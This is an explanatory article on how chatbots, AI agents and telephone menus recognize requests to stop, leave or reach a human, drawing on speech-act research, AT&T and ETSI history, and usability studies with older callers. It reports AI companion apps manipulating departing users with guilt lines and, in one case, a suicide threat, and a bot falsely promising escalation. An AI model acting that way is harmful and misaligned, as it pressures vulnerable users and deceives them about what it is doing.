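# Requests to stop or reach a person, and AI systems that honor only certain wordings

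## What an exit request is and how a system recognizes one

An exit request is anything a person says or does to stop an automated system's action, end contact with the system, or reach a human. Telephone menus, customer-service chatbots, companion apps and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as sorting mail or editing files) all receive such requests. Many of these systems offer only a phrase-dependent exit, which works only when the request matches wording that the designers chose in advance and that the person asking rarely knows.

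Exxact's *Chatbot Escalation Failure*, an undated help-center page from a seller of computing hardware, describes a customer who told the company's web chatbot that they were "trying to buy compute but nobody is answering" and also wrote "no I want to speak to an agent". Although the request was explicit, the bot sent links to the sales FAQ twice, then a link to a support-ticket form, and no employee ever joined the conversation. Exxact marked the page as provisional and had only this one ticket to go on, so the case does not show how common the problem is.

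That customer wanted a handoff, the transfer of a conversation from an automated system to a person. Other people want to stop a running action, as when a user sees an agent deleting the wrong files. Time matters more here than in a customer service queue, because the agent may delete another file with every second of delay.

Other people just want to end contact. They can close the app without the system's cooperation, but a fair number say goodbye first. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. They also sent scripted farewells to six companion apps. Flourish let the user go every time, but they classed 37% of the other five apps' replies as emotional manipulation, with lines such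 as "You're leaving already?" Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, heard similar accounts of apps repeatedly coaxing users into more conversation from 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions.

### Direct requests, polite forms and hints

Taken literally, "I want to speak to an agent" is a statement of the customer's wishes, not a request. In *Indirect speech acts* (1979, first published in 1975), Searle discusses a very similar sentence, "I want you to do it". The speaker means the statement and, by making it, also makes a request. Searle calls this an indirect speech act.

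A hearer can recognize a question as a request because any sincere request rests on certain conditions, such as the hearer being able to do the thing and the speaker wanting it done. Mentioning one of these conditions is often enough to convey the request. "Can you put me through?" is literally about ability, but a clerk who answered "yes" and stayed on the line would have missed the request. The hearer also relies heavily on context. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) gives the example of "Is Julia at home?", which on the telephone can be a request to fetch Julia as well as a question.

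People make requests indirectly mainly out of politeness. Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, compared three unrelated languages, Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English, and found strikingly similar ways of building polite speech. They explain this through "face", roughly a person's self-esteem in dealings with others, which a blunt demand can threaten. eLanguages' *social interaction and face* applies their scheme to someone at a bus stop who has no money for the fare. That person can demand cash outright, appeal to friendship ("Be a pal"), or apologize and ask whether they might possibly borrow some. They can also go "off record" by saying "Oh no, I'm out of cash" and hoping that somebody offers, or they can walk home without asking. Similarly, a user of an automated system who finds asking too awkward or too much work gives up, and the system has no request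 to recognize.

Many people stay polite with a machine, even though it has no face to threaten. De Freitas and colleagues coded 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a chatbot had tried to stop them from leaving, and found courteous or softened replies in 42.8% of them.

The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project compared how speakers of different languages make requests and ranked the forms by directness, from the bare imperative ("Move your car") to the mild hint ("We don't want any crowding"). The scale has three main levels: direct requests, which name the wanted act; conventionally indirect requests, which use a customary polite form; and hints, which don't name the act.

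| Step | To stop an action | To reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | "Stop deleting those." | "Transfer me to an agent." |
| Conventionally indirect request | "Could you hold off on that?" | "Could I talk to someone?" |
| Hint | "Those aren't the files I meant." | "My daughter usually does this for me." |

The scale differs slightly from Searle's classification. Searle treats "I want you to do it" as indirect, while the project classifies statements of wanting as direct. The project's choice is more useful for exit requests because "I want to speak to an agent" at least contains the words a system would need to recognize it.

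Which forms count as customary also depends on the language. The linguist Gao points out that a bare imperative can be very impolite in English when the speaker has no power over the hearer, yet in Chinese it is the most proper and efficient way to make a request. Translating a list of polite English formulas will therefore not produce the customary forms in another language.

Clark ran five experiments on how people respond to differently worded requests. In the first, a caller telephoned 150 shops to learn their closing time, using one of five wordings with each, 30 shops per wording. When the caller asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", 97% of merchants simply gave the time, and none answered only "yes". "Do you close before seven tonight?" is a less established way to ask for the closing time. Of the merchants asked this, 13% answered only the literal question, 57% answered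 it and added the closing time, and 27% gave the time alone. Before answering, 14% also showed some sign of trouble, such as asking "The time we close?" No merchant did so when asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?"

Shopkeepers hear that question all day, so this was an easy test, yet some of them still took the less conventional wording literally. Clark also mentions a vaguer version, "Stores seem to close early now", which has no words that mark it as a request. Adding "please" shows the difference between a conventional request and a hint. The word fits easily into "Could I please talk to someone?" but has no natural place in "My daughter usually does this for me". A patient designer could collect most of the customary polite forms in a language but could not hope to collect the hints, because almost any sentence can be a hint in the right situation.

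### Five ways to recognize a request

Suppose a bank's automated assistant receives four messages: "Stop", "Could I talk to someone?", "My daughter usually does this for me", and "How do I stop a standing order?" The last one contains the word "stop" but only asks how to cancel a regular payment. The results in the table are predictions based on how each method works in a typical setup, not measurements.

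| Method | "Stop" | "Could I talk to someone?" | "My daughter usually does this for me" | "How do I stop a standing order?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Catches it | Misses it, unless the list has the full sentence | Misses it | Rightly ignores it |
| Keyword spotting | Catches it | Misses it, unless "talk to someone" is on the list | Misses it | Stops by mistake |
| Intent classifier | Catches it | Usually catches it | Usually misses it | Usually ignores it |
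| Language model with tools | Catches it if it calls the tool | Catches it if it calls the tool | May catch it, given enough context | Usually ignores it |
| Button or key | Needs no message | Needs no message | Needs no message | Does not read it |

Exact matching compares the whole message with a fixed list of accepted phrases. Most programs first convert the message to lower case and strip the punctuation; without that step, even "Stop!" fails. "Stop please" still fails unless someone has added it to the list. The method is fast and predictable, and it can run in the harness without calling the language model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it messages and carries out its actions. The agent software OpenClaw checks for stop phrases this way.

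Keyword spotting looks for listed words anywhere in a message. De Freitas and colleagues used it to count farewells in their data. Their list held 60 expressions, including "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl", along with common misspellings. The method ignored case and matched only whole words, so the "bye" inside "goodbye" did not count as a separate match. A manual check of a sample found it highly accurate. But errors matter less when counting farewells afterward than in a live trigger, which has to act on each match, so the standing-order question becomes a problem there.

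Exxact proposed a similar remedy for its own chatbot, an immediate transfer or callback whenever a customer says "speak to an agent", "talk to a person" or something like it. That would cover the customer's plain request but probably not "nobody is answering", which hinted at the same thing.

Users learn which phrases are on the lists and say them even when they are untrue. ConsumerAffairs' *Stuck with an AI bot?* advises saying "cancel service" or "close account", because companies quickly put customers through to a human if they might leave. Somebody with a technical fault then gets help by pretending to quit. The trick works only for people who have heard of it, and it puts a false reason for the call into the company's records.

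An intent classifier is a trained model that sorts each message into one of a set of purposes. The designers choose the purposes, such as "check balance", "report lost card" and "wants an agent", then write or collect example sentences for each and train the model on them. The classifier gives every purpose a score for each new message, and the system acts on the highest one if it clears a threshold. Otherwise it asks the user to rephrase. "Could I talk to someone?" scores well under "wants an agent" even if that exact sentence was never among the examples, because it resembles sentences that a sensible designer would have included. The remark about the daughter resembles none of the examples for "wants an agent". It may well be classified as "add a family member to the account", which is worse than no match because the system would act on the wrong purpose instead of asking the user to rephrase.

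A language model can recognize an exit request without a separate step. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of its tools, such as one that transfers the user and one that halts the task. The model then generates either text or a tool call, and the harness carries out any call. Because the model receives the whole conversation, it may recognize a request that the user only hints at. If the user has failed three times to enter a security code and then mentions the daughter, offering human help is the obvious reply.

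Controlled tests can measure whether models reliably draw such inferences, but the form of the test matters. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of meaning in context, including requests like "Can you open the window?" A common format is multiple choice, where the model picks the right interpretation from a list. That is much easier than noticing an exit request unprompted during another task and then calling the right tool. A model can also write "I'll connect you now" without generating the call, in which case the user is not connected.

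A control that needs no language, such as an on-screen button or a telephone key, avoids all of this. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave participants a prominent "End Conversation" button, which worked whatever the participant had typed. But the button appeared only after the chatbot had replied to the farewell, and participants who pressed it then had to confirm their choice in a second window.

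### Where an exit can fail

Recognizing the words is one step in a longer process. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, distinguished four states a listener can be in after someone speaks: the listener did not notice anything, noticed that the other person spoke, heard the words correctly, or understood what the speaker meant. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applied the idea to computers and added steps after understanding. In one example, Don emails Michael to suggest lunch at a restaurant named Arizona. Michael's computer has to be on, and Michael has to see the message, work out which Arizona Don means, and be willing and able to come. Don also needs some sign that all this has happened.

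An exit request can break down at any of the corresponding points.

An exit request may reach the model too late or not at all, and improving the model's understanding of English will not prevent this. Speech recognition may drop a quiet "no". A harness may hold new messages until the current action ends, so a "stop" typed during a long deletion reaches the model after the files are gone.

The system may receive the message and not understand it, which is where the five methods differ.

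A system may recognize an exit request and still not act on it. There may be no employee on duty, the designers may have given the model no transfer tool, or the operator may prefer that the user stay. Of the 374 companion-app replies that De Freitas and colleagues classed as manipulative, only about 3% carried on as though the user had never said goodbye. Most of the others, such as "You're leaving already?", make sense only as answers to a goodbye. One participant told Chen and Hiniker about an AI companion that produced a suicide threat when the user suggested ending the relationship. Better language understanding would not help these users, because the systems already recognized that they wanted to leave.

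Finally, the system may not give the user reliable evidence of whether it has acted. Brennan describes Don copying two files to a directory called "public" on an older computer system. Each time, the machine shows a bare prompt, and Don assumes that the copy worked. But the directory does not exist, and the second file has overwritten the first. Experienced users of such systems learn to check after every command. Someone who types "stop" to an agent and sees an empty line has the same problem, with more at stake. According to Clark and Brennan, people ordinarily look for positive evidence that the other party has understood, and do not settle for the absence of complaints.

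False evidence that a request is being honored is worse than no evidence. CallSphere, a vendor of chat agents, describes a bot that tells the customer "I will escalate this" when no human is coming. The customer then waits, which they would not have done had they known.

The Exxact ticket could be a case of misunderstanding or of inaction. The bot may not have recognized the request, or it may have recognized it when nobody was there to take the conversation. The customer could not tell which. Exxact's proposed list of trigger phrases would help only if the bot had not recognized the request. The company seems to have considered the other possibility too, since it also recommended that the bot take contact details and promise a callback when no agent is free.

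### Missed exits and false exits

A missed exit is an exit request that the system does not act on. A false exit is a stop or transfer that the system triggers when the user did not want one. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because a recognizer has only partial evidence of what the user wants. Adding "someone" to a keyword list catches "Could I talk to someone?" but also transfers the customer who writes "Someone sent me money by mistake" and only wants to read a statement. Similarly, lowering a classifier's threshold catches more hints, but also more messages that only look like hints.

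How far to lower the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is an exit request, *M* the cost of missing a real one, and *F* the cost of a false exit. Ignoring the message has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is therefore the better bet whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing an exit request and acting on a false one do equal harm, the system should act when a request is more likely than not. If an agent is deleting mail and a missed stop would do 99 times the damage of a needless pause, it should pause at anything above a 1% chance. A single threshold for every kind of exit makes little sense, because a false stop that the user can undo with one word does little harm, while a false transfer uses up an employee's time.

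The formula doesn't account for who bears the consequences of each error. The company pays for a false transfer directly, in wages, but most of the harm from a missed request falls on the customer. Many companies also judge their systems by the containment rate, the share of contacts that an automated system finishes without a person, so a missed request for a human can count as a success. The Exxact ticket closed with no human reply and would count as a success by containment alone, although Exxact says the failure probably lost it a sale.

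Better evidence can reduce both errors. A language model that reads the whole conversation has more evidence than a keyword list that checks one message. Asking also helps. Some of Clark's shopkeepers, unsure what the caller wanted, asked "The time we close?" and got an answer a second later. A chatbot can check about as quickly by asking "Would you like me to get a person?" If an agent is already carrying out an action, such as a deletion, it has to pause before asking, or the action will continue while the user types the answer.

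## What telephone menus did with callers who wanted an operator

American callers have long dialed 0 to reach an operator. When companies began to answer their phones with interactive voice response (IVR), a system that callers steer by keypad or speech, many kept 0 as the key for a person. The telephone network did not require this, so a company could give the key another meaning or none. British callers dialed 100 for operator assistance, according to Edgington and Attwater's *Building and automatic receptionist*.

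Pressing 0 needs no speech recognition, but it helps only callers who know or guess that it works. Everyone else has to listen to the menu. XP123's *A Telephone Pattern Language*, an undated page of design notes, recommends putting the option for reaching a human after all the others. *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications*, an article from AT&T Labs, criticizes menus because callers must remember arbitrary links between numbers and actions, and because the broad labels in a main menu make it hard to tell which one covers a given problem.

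Many telephones had no keypad. Wilpon (1994) reports in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* that more than 80% of Japanese telephones had rotary dials in 1981, and that touch-tone service had reached less than 5% of the Spanish market when AT&T installed a speech system there in 1991. That system recognized the words *uno*, *dos* and *tres*, which let callers choose among nine topics in two steps, but none of these words was a request for a person.

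### Five expressions for an operator call

In 1985 AT&T began to study whether speech recognition could take over one part of the operator's job, finding out how the caller wanted to bill a call. The machine needed to recognize only five expressions: "collect", "calling card", "third number", "person-to-person" and "operator", which callers could say to reach a person.

*AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that AT&T had decided to use the system nationally and expected it to replace 3,000 to 6,000 operators by the end of 1994. *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* (The Christian Science Monitor) described the change for callers. Someone who dialed 0 and a long-distance number would now reach a computer that asked what kind of call it was.

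AT&T let callers say "operator" at any time to reach a person, and an operator would also come on the line if a caller appeared to be having trouble. If the second feature worked as described, callers who asked for help in the wrong words would appear to be having trouble and reach a person anyway. But AT&T gave this description before the national launch, and it included no figures on how often operators stepped in or how long callers struggled first.

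Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, expected confusion and told the paper that the system will hang up if the person receiving a collect call answers "I don't know" instead of "no". This was a prediction, not an observed failure. "Know" and "no" sound the same, so a recognizer set to detect a refusal could mistake "I don't know" for one.

### When callers said more than the word

Many early recognizers assumed that callers would say a listed word and nothing else. According to Wilpon, about 20% of utterances in AT&T's 1985 trials contained the right command plus extra sound, which could be background noise or the rest of a sentence, as in "I want to make a collect call please". Because this figure counts utterances rather than callers and combines background noise with longer requests, we can't tell from it what share of callers used their own phrasing.

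Other telephone companies had the same problem. NYNEX, a regional company in the northeastern United States, had a service that asked callers to say the number they had just dialed. In *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, Yashchin and Ortel (1991) found extra speech in 14% of 1,636 recorded utterances and no speech in another 32%. Even when callers said only digits, the recognizer got the whole number right just 49% of the time. In *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using parametric models*, Poza, de la Torre and colleagues (1991) reported much lower recognition rates in a public news service they ran over the Spanish telephone network than in the laboratory. They blamed this mainly on human factors, such as callers speaking fluently when asked for isolated words.

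Recognizers built for isolated words had a serious weakness in handling exit requests. They could miss an ordinary sentence such as "Could I speak to an operator, please?"

AT&T's remedy was keyword spotting, which it called wordspotting. Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues (1990), in *Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models*, built statistical models of the vocabulary words and separate "filler" models of other speech and background noise. The recognizer looks for the sequence of models that best fits the recording. For "I'd like to make a collect call please", a good fit would be filler, then "collect", then filler again, and the system acts on "collect". It handles the polite request for an operator the same way.

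In field trials, the system with wordspotting automated about 95% of the calls that were candidates for automation. Wilpon thought it "grossly naive" to expect hundreds of millions of customers to use only the listed words, and said wordspotting had begun to shift the burden from customers to the machine.

Callers still had to say one of the five expressions, and a hint such as "There's something wrong with my line, is anybody there?" contains none of them. Recognizers of the time were also poor at rejection, which means detecting that a caller is talking about something else, so the system might respond to the hint by setting up a collect call.

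### "How may I help you?"

By the mid-1990s AT&T researchers were trying to do without the word list. *How May I Help You?* (Gorin, Riccardi and Wright, 1999) describes an experimental system meant to act on "what people actually say" rather than what its designers would like them to say. The system, an early intent classifier attached to a speech recognizer, asked callers the question in the title and sorted each answer into one of 15 kinds of request.

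The project began by studying calls to human operators to learn how callers phrased their requests and how operators asked for clarification. The system looked for "salient phrases", groups of words that predict a particular kind of request. The AT&T Labs article gives the example "Yes, I just made a call to a wrong telephone number". The words "wrong telephone number" suggest that the caller wants credit for a misdialed call, and so, less obviously, do the words "I just made". If the recognizer mistakes "wrong" for "long", the other phrase still points to the right request. Because of this redundancy, the system could classify 97% of requests correctly while getting 32% of the words wrong.

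This was an improvement for callers who did not know the menu's words. Long sentences, which had been an obstacle for the early recognizers, now gave the system extra evidence. Someone could say "I don't understand this charge on my bill" and be sent to a suitable customer-service agent without asking for a person. *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, by Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, describes such callers as a very large set of users with no training in what the system could and could not do.

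The designers still chose the 15 categories, and people say all sorts of things to an operator. Edgington and Attwater list simple inquiries, malicious calls, confused customers and "the plain odd" among the calls to British operators, and quote one caller who laughed while claiming to be Satan. The 97% also doesn't show how well the system served people who wanted a human, because it is an overall rate and a classifier can score well overall while doing badly on one category.

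Callers also spoke differently depending on what they thought was listening. The AT&T team tried four greetings on 545 callers, with a hidden experimenter choosing the system's replies. Callers used fewer words to state their requests when a long greeting told them they were talking to a machine, and fewer still when the same greeting was in a synthetic voice. They were not very happy with either. In a 1997 study, the team found that playing a brief sound effect before "How may I help you?" influenced callers in much the same way as the long greeting and took less time. Exit requests probably change in the same way. If so, examples collected from calls to human operators are an imperfect guide to what the same people will say to a machine.

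### Attempts to agree on the words

Other engineers accepted that systems would recognize fixed words and tried to make those words the same everywhere. The Telephone Speech Standards Committee wanted standard commands for tasks that many services share, and hoped to avoid the mistakes of touch-tone menus, according to Gallaudet University's *Telephone Speech Standards Committee (TSSC)*. The committee published its work on universal commands in April 2000.

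The speech-software company Nuance built on these proposals. *SpeechObjects Specification V1.0* (Burnett, 2000) defines a universal command as one the speaker can say at any point in any dialog, but it also lets each application change what a command does or disable it. Nuance's *Creating universal commands*, an undated page for developers, lists four: "cancel", "exit", "help" and "operator". Developers can turn off all four by setting one value to "none".

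Leaving "operator" switched on does not connect callers to a person unless a developer writes the transfer. Nuance's default response to the word is to play a simple error message and exit the application, and the company describes its defaults as "not terribly useful".

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) produced a much fuller vocabulary, *Generic spoken command vocabulary for ICT devices and services* (ES 202 076, 2002). It covered five languages and included a word for each of the three kinds of exit request.

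| Purpose | English | French | German | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a person | Operator | Assistance | Hotline, Service | Operatore, Assistenza | Operador |
| Stop the current operation | Stop | Stop | Stopp, Abbruch | Stop, Interrompi | Cancelar |
| End the session | Goodbye | Quitter, Au revoir | Beenden | Spegni, Fine | Salir |

The Spanish "Cancelar" in this list also means "undo the last action" in ETSI's editing commands, where English uses a separate word, "Cancel". A system therefore has to tell from the context whether the speaker wants to stop something or undo it.

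ETSI chose the words partly through two web surveys. In the first, it described each function without using any likely command word and asked people what they would say. In the second, a different group picked from the most common answers. The surveys had 329 participants in total, across all five languages. Experts then weighed the results against the published literature, their own experience and the risk that a recognizer would confuse similar-sounding words. ETSI would have recommended "Helpdesk" for reaching a person at an IT service, but a recognizer could confuse it with "Help" in several languages.

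The surveys also showed how little people agree on command words. ETSI gives individual answers only for the function that lists the available commands. Of 24 first suggestions, six were exactly "Options", five were "Menu", and the rest included "Hello" and "What can I do". In the second survey, "List commands" got 35.3% of the vote and "Options" 29.4%, yet the experts chose "Options". Most of the first group would have missed that standard word on their first try. ETSI gives no such breakdown for "Operator" or "Stop". Agreement on those may well have been better, since they are more familiar words.

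A later edition, ETSI's *Generic spoken command vocabulary for ICT devices and services* (2009), extended the list to 30 languages and kept "Operator" and "Stop" as the English commands. This time interviewers questioned people mostly by telephone, because a web survey would have missed many older people and countries with little internet access. Most languages had 25 to 60 interviews. Participants came from three age groups, but they were the interviewers' acquaintances or acquaintances of those people. The commands for reaching a person vary a good deal, and some are not literal translations of "operator". The Irish command is "Duine" (person), the Hungarian is "Segítség" (help), and the Norwegian is "Ring kundeservice" (call customer service).

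A caller could say the standard word and still not reach a person. The 2002 edition required a service with no operators to accept the word "Operator" anyway and give the caller some guidance. The 2009 edition changed this requirement to a "should", which in a technical standard is a recommendation. The 2002 edition also allowed designers to suspend the common commands where they might interfere, for instance while a customer confirms a financial transaction, which is when some customers will want a person.

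### Why the exit cost money

Companies automated operator calls so that they would need fewer operators. Wilpon put the economic impact at well over $100 million a year and acknowledged that the company generally benefits when a machine replaces a person whom callers could already reach. Those callers "may not be sympathetic to technology failures", whereas customers generally benefit from a new service, such as banking by phone, and may forgive a few errors. Each caller who gets through to an operator reduces the saving, because the company pays for both the operator and the machine.

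Companies measured success by how many calls they automated. AT&T reported this as a share of suitable calls. eWeek's *Intelligence On the Line* describes a product that let a phone company process 70% of its calling-card or collect calls without a live operator. These figures measure much the same thing as a containment rate, though Wilpon did not use that term.

Such a target rewards a company for making the exit harder to find. Suppose 100 people call, the machine handles 70, and the other 30 ask for an operator. If the company removes that option and ten of the 30 hang up, only 20 calls reach a person. Containment rises from 70% to 80% if the company counts the abandoned calls as finished, even though the machine has helped no additional callers. Disabling the 0 key or the word "operator" can have this effect, and so can putting the operator option at the end of a long menu. None of these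 documents reports how many companies acted on this incentive.

AT&T's published figures cover words recognized, requests sorted, calls automated and caller satisfaction. They don't count the callers who wanted an operator and didn't get one. To count them, AT&T would have needed to go through recordings, mark every caller who wanted an operator, however they put it, and check how many got one. The Los Angeles Times reported that four out of five people who used the system in the Dallas test rated it "good" or "excellent". The ratings don't show how many of the remaining fifth had tried and failed to reach a person.

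Callers shared what they learned about reaching an operator. In 2005 the American software entrepreneur Paul English published a list of key presses and phrases that got through to a person at particular companies, and it grew into the website GetHuman. Instructions of this kind tell callers, for example, to press 0 several times or to keep repeating "agent". They can work well until the company changes its menu, and then someone has to find a new way through by trial and error. The ConsumerAffairs advice to say "cancel service" is another example.

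## Surveys and usability tests with older callers

Surveys and laboratory tests give some idea of how callers in general got on with phone menus. Many of these studies focus on older people, who generally liked the menus less than younger people did and got less done with them.

### What callers reported

In 1997 Katz, Aspden and Reich published a survey of 912 Americans about telephones, voicemail and IVR. Miller's 2013 University of Ottawa doctoral thesis, *Interactive Voice Response Systems and Older Adults*, summarizes the results. Older people had more negative attitudes toward IVR, and age was the demographic variable most strongly related to those attitudes. Education, income and gender had no clear relation to attitudes toward IVR.

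Among respondents aged 65 and older, 55% said they had reached the person they wanted on their last IVR call, and 63% said they had accomplished what they called for. Some must therefore have got what they needed without reaching that person, so the remaining 45% did not all try and fail to get out of the menu. Some may have found that the person was out, and others may have got their answer from the menu. The figures also don't show how callers tried to get through.

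Across all ages, 70% had difficulty describing their problem to an IVR, 70% had to listen to irrelevant options, and 42% had met choices that led nowhere. Only 20% felt in control while using one. The figure on describing a problem is the most relevant to wording, but describing a problem is a different task from asking for a person. A caller who can't explain a billing error to a machine may still know how to say "operator", and has more reason than most callers to want one.

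The best predictor of a positive attitude was how well the person's most recent IVR call had gone. Older people's dislike of IVR systems may therefore come partly from bad calls, not only from a general distrust of machines.

Settle, Dillon and Alreck got similar results from 800 American adults in 1999, again by Miller's account. Older respondents disliked automated phone systems more and used them less. More than a quarter of all respondents thought the systems they had encountered were badly set up. The researchers recommended offering fewer options at each menu level and providing operators for callers who needed them.

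Dean (2008), in *What's wrong with IVR self-service*, asked more directly about access to a person. Respondents strongly preferred a human operator and disliked having no initial choice between an operator and the machine. Older respondents were more cynical about IVR and the companies using it, but the oldest group started at 49, so the result is weak evidence about people in their eighties. Satisfaction depended mainly on how fast the transaction went, so some of the preference for a person may be a wish to finish the call quickly.

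Researchers connected with Katz repeated the exercise in a 2015 online survey of 1,321 Americans. Groshek, Cutino and Walsh (2016) report in *People hate phone menus and don't trust virtual assistants like Siri* that 90% wanted a live agent at the start of a customer-service contact and 83% had reached one by the end. Interactions, an industry group, paid for the survey.

| Complaint about IVR | 1997 survey | 2015 survey |
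|---|---|---|
| Hard to describe the problem | 70% | 69% |
| Irrelevant options | 70% | 75% |

Because the two surveys recruited people differently, small differences between their results mean little. Still, the same complaints were about as common after 18 years of progress in speech recognition.

Groshek and his colleagues also interviewed 50 people and heard about more ways around the menu. One woman in her thirties pretended not to speak English. Many people opened a live chat with the company while on hold or stuck in the IVR.

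Mays, Katz and Groshek (2022), in *Mediated Communication and Customer Service Experiences*, used the same survey to separate age from other influences. Older respondents liked automated service less than younger ones did, and liked service from a person slightly more. But age, gender, income and education together explained only 5.6% of the variation in attitudes to automated service, while recent customer-service experiences explained another 12.5%. This fits Katz's earlier finding about the last call.

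People who rarely go online, including many older people, could hardly take part in the survey. The paper also gives the average age as 29, which is much too young for a sample that supposedly matched the American adult population. If this is a coding error that shifted every age by the same amount, the relation between age and attitudes still holds. The survey also predates customer-service bots built on today's language models.

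### Tests on working phone systems

Surveys depend on what people remember about their calls, but for *Automated telephone answering systems and aging*, Dulude (2002) watched people make calls. She gave 22 older women and 22 female university students the same six tasks on six real systems, five operated by keypad and one by speech.

*Cool stuff and UX resources*, a newsletter from the consultancy Human Factors International, reports that 82% of the students completed five or six tasks. Among the older women, 32% completed five or six, 50% completed only one or two, and few were in between, a split that an average would have hidden.

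Both age groups ran into the same problems, mainly ambiguous options and speech that was too fast. Most of the students recovered from their mistakes, unlike most of the older women. One error often led to another, because a caller who fell behind the list of options would guess, land in the wrong menu and have no way back. In one task the women had to ask about a flight "tomorrow", and the older ones were seven times as likely to forget this and ask about today.

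The speech system had the highest success rate of the six, according to Human Factors International, although it required the second-highest number of choices. But only the younger women rated it highly. Because the test included only one speech system, there is no way to tell whether speech itself helped or this system was better designed.

Sharit, Czaja and colleagues (2003) used two simulated systems, one for a bank and one for a utility company. Accounts differ on whether the sample had 195 or 196 people and whether the oldest was 82 or 91. Wolters, Georgila and colleagues (2009) summarize the results in *Being Old Doesn't Mean Acting Old*. Older people did worse than young and middle-aged people on both easy and very complex tasks, and they took longer. They improved when they had a diagram of the menu in front of them. On a real system, such a diagram could also show callers where the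 operator option is, so they would not have to listen through the menu to find it.

Sharit's team found that people with better working memory did better. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, such as remembering option 2 while judging whether option 5 is a closer match. But the analysis did not adjust for age or education, according to Miller, so those factors might partly explain the result.

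Miller tested this more thoroughly, with 185 people aged 65 to 92. Each made four calls to real systems and then took full batteries of intelligence and memory tests.

| System and task | Input | Responses needed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service Canada: who qualifies for an old age pension | Keypad | 4 | 52.4% |
| Statistics Canada: the local unemployment rate | Keypad | 5 | 57.8% |
| United Airlines: a flight tomorrow evening | Speech | 12 | 21.6% |
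| Air Canada: a flight tomorrow at noon | Keypad | 13 | 24.9% |

About a fifth of participants (20.5%) completed none of the tasks, and only 3.2% completed all four. The longer tasks were much harder. Everyone did them last, so tiredness may have contributed, although the four calls took only about 20 minutes in total. Participants did no better with the speech system than with the keypad system of similar length, which is a reason for caution about Dulude's result.

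Age alone explained about 5% of the variation in how many tasks people completed. Adding working memory raised this to about 20%, and adding auditory memory (memory for things heard) raised it to 28%. Reasoning, verbal comprehension, processing speed and visual memory did not reliably explain any more. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but two people of the same age could clearly have very different chances of success with a phone menu.

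Some of the failures came from specific design choices. At one level of the Statistics Canada menu, the option for unemployment rates was called "labour force", with no explanation, which prevented about a quarter of participants from completing the task. An operator option called "member services" might well cause the same trouble for callers who know they want a person, though Miller's tasks did not include one.

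Air Canada's system asked callers to type airport codes and required 0 for the letter Z, which most telephones put on the 9 key. Callers who pressed 9 entered a loop that many could not escape. Pressing 0, the traditional way to reach an operator, would not have helped much, because at that point in the call it stood for Z. During this task, 62 of the 185 participants gave up.

### Ratings from people who had failed

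Companies often judge phone systems by asking customers to rate them. In *Older People's Attitudes Toward Interactive Voice Response Systems*, Miller, Aubé and colleagues (2014) compared the 185 participants' ratings with the number of tasks each person completed. People who completed more tasks gave somewhat higher ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.19, where 1 is a perfect match).

About half of the participants (50.8%) completed no more than two tasks and still gave the systems high ratings. This figure overstates the mismatch between ratings and performance. Any total above 120 counted as high, although the average was about 128, so some "high" ratings were below average. The group also included people who had completed half of the tasks. Even so, a company that relied on ratings would have missed many of the failures. Likewise, the high ratings in AT&T's Dallas test may not mean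 that callers completed their tasks.

The people who gave high ratings despite failing tended to have lower intelligence scores. They did not differ from the others in age, education or self-reported memory problems. The study does not explain their high ratings. They may have blamed themselves or may not have realized that they had the wrong information.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments tested whether people could use a menu, not whether they could get out of one. Miller's design largely ruled out getting out, because participants were told to use only the automated menus and not to choose the operator option. If an operator came on the line anyway, the task ended.

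This usually happened because the caller had made so many errors that the system transferred the call automatically, or because the caller had pressed the operator option despite the instructions. For a real customer, either could have been a good outcome. The thesis does not report how many participants reached an operator in each way, which would have been useful evidence about exit requests. The completion rates therefore show how well older people coped without a human operator, and probably overstate how many would have failed in everyday life, where callers can ask for one.

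The tests do contain some indirect evidence. All four systems were meant to let callers repeat a menu or go back a step, but they often mentioned the keys for this only at the start of the call. Twenty-six percent of participants never used the repeat command, and 28% used it only once. Miller suggests these callers had forgotten the keys by the time they needed them.

An exit phrase could fail in the same way. Callers who hear at the start that they can say "agent" at any time may have to remember the word through a dozen steps. But memory scores did not predict how often Miller's participants used the repeat and back commands, which counts somewhat against her explanation. Perhaps many participants never took in the instructions. An experiment could test this by announcing the exit phrase once to some callers and at every step to others.

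Human Factors International describes a study in which Suhm and colleagues counted attempts to reach a person. Of 95,904 callers to a keypad system, 24.9% pressed 0 immediately. The researchers sent another 3,759 randomly chosen callers to a speech system that asked why they were calling, and 88.5% gave a reason. On average, the speech system routed callers in less than half the time the keypad system took.

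Fewer callers apparently tried to get around the speech system, but this doesn't mean that fewer wanted a person. The system was mainly meant to direct each call to a suitable employee, so callers could reach a person by describing their problem. The figures also leave out callers who wanted a person but didn't know about the 0 key, and the newsletter doesn't break the figures down by age.

### Too embarrassed to ask

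Miller also ran focus groups with 26 people aged 65 and older. Nearly all had used an IVR in the previous six months, and most avoided IVRs when they could. They complained about confusing instructions, long waits for an operator and being unable to reach one at all. Some said systems had cut them off for responding too slowly. TelAsk Technologies, an IVR company, helped fund the research.

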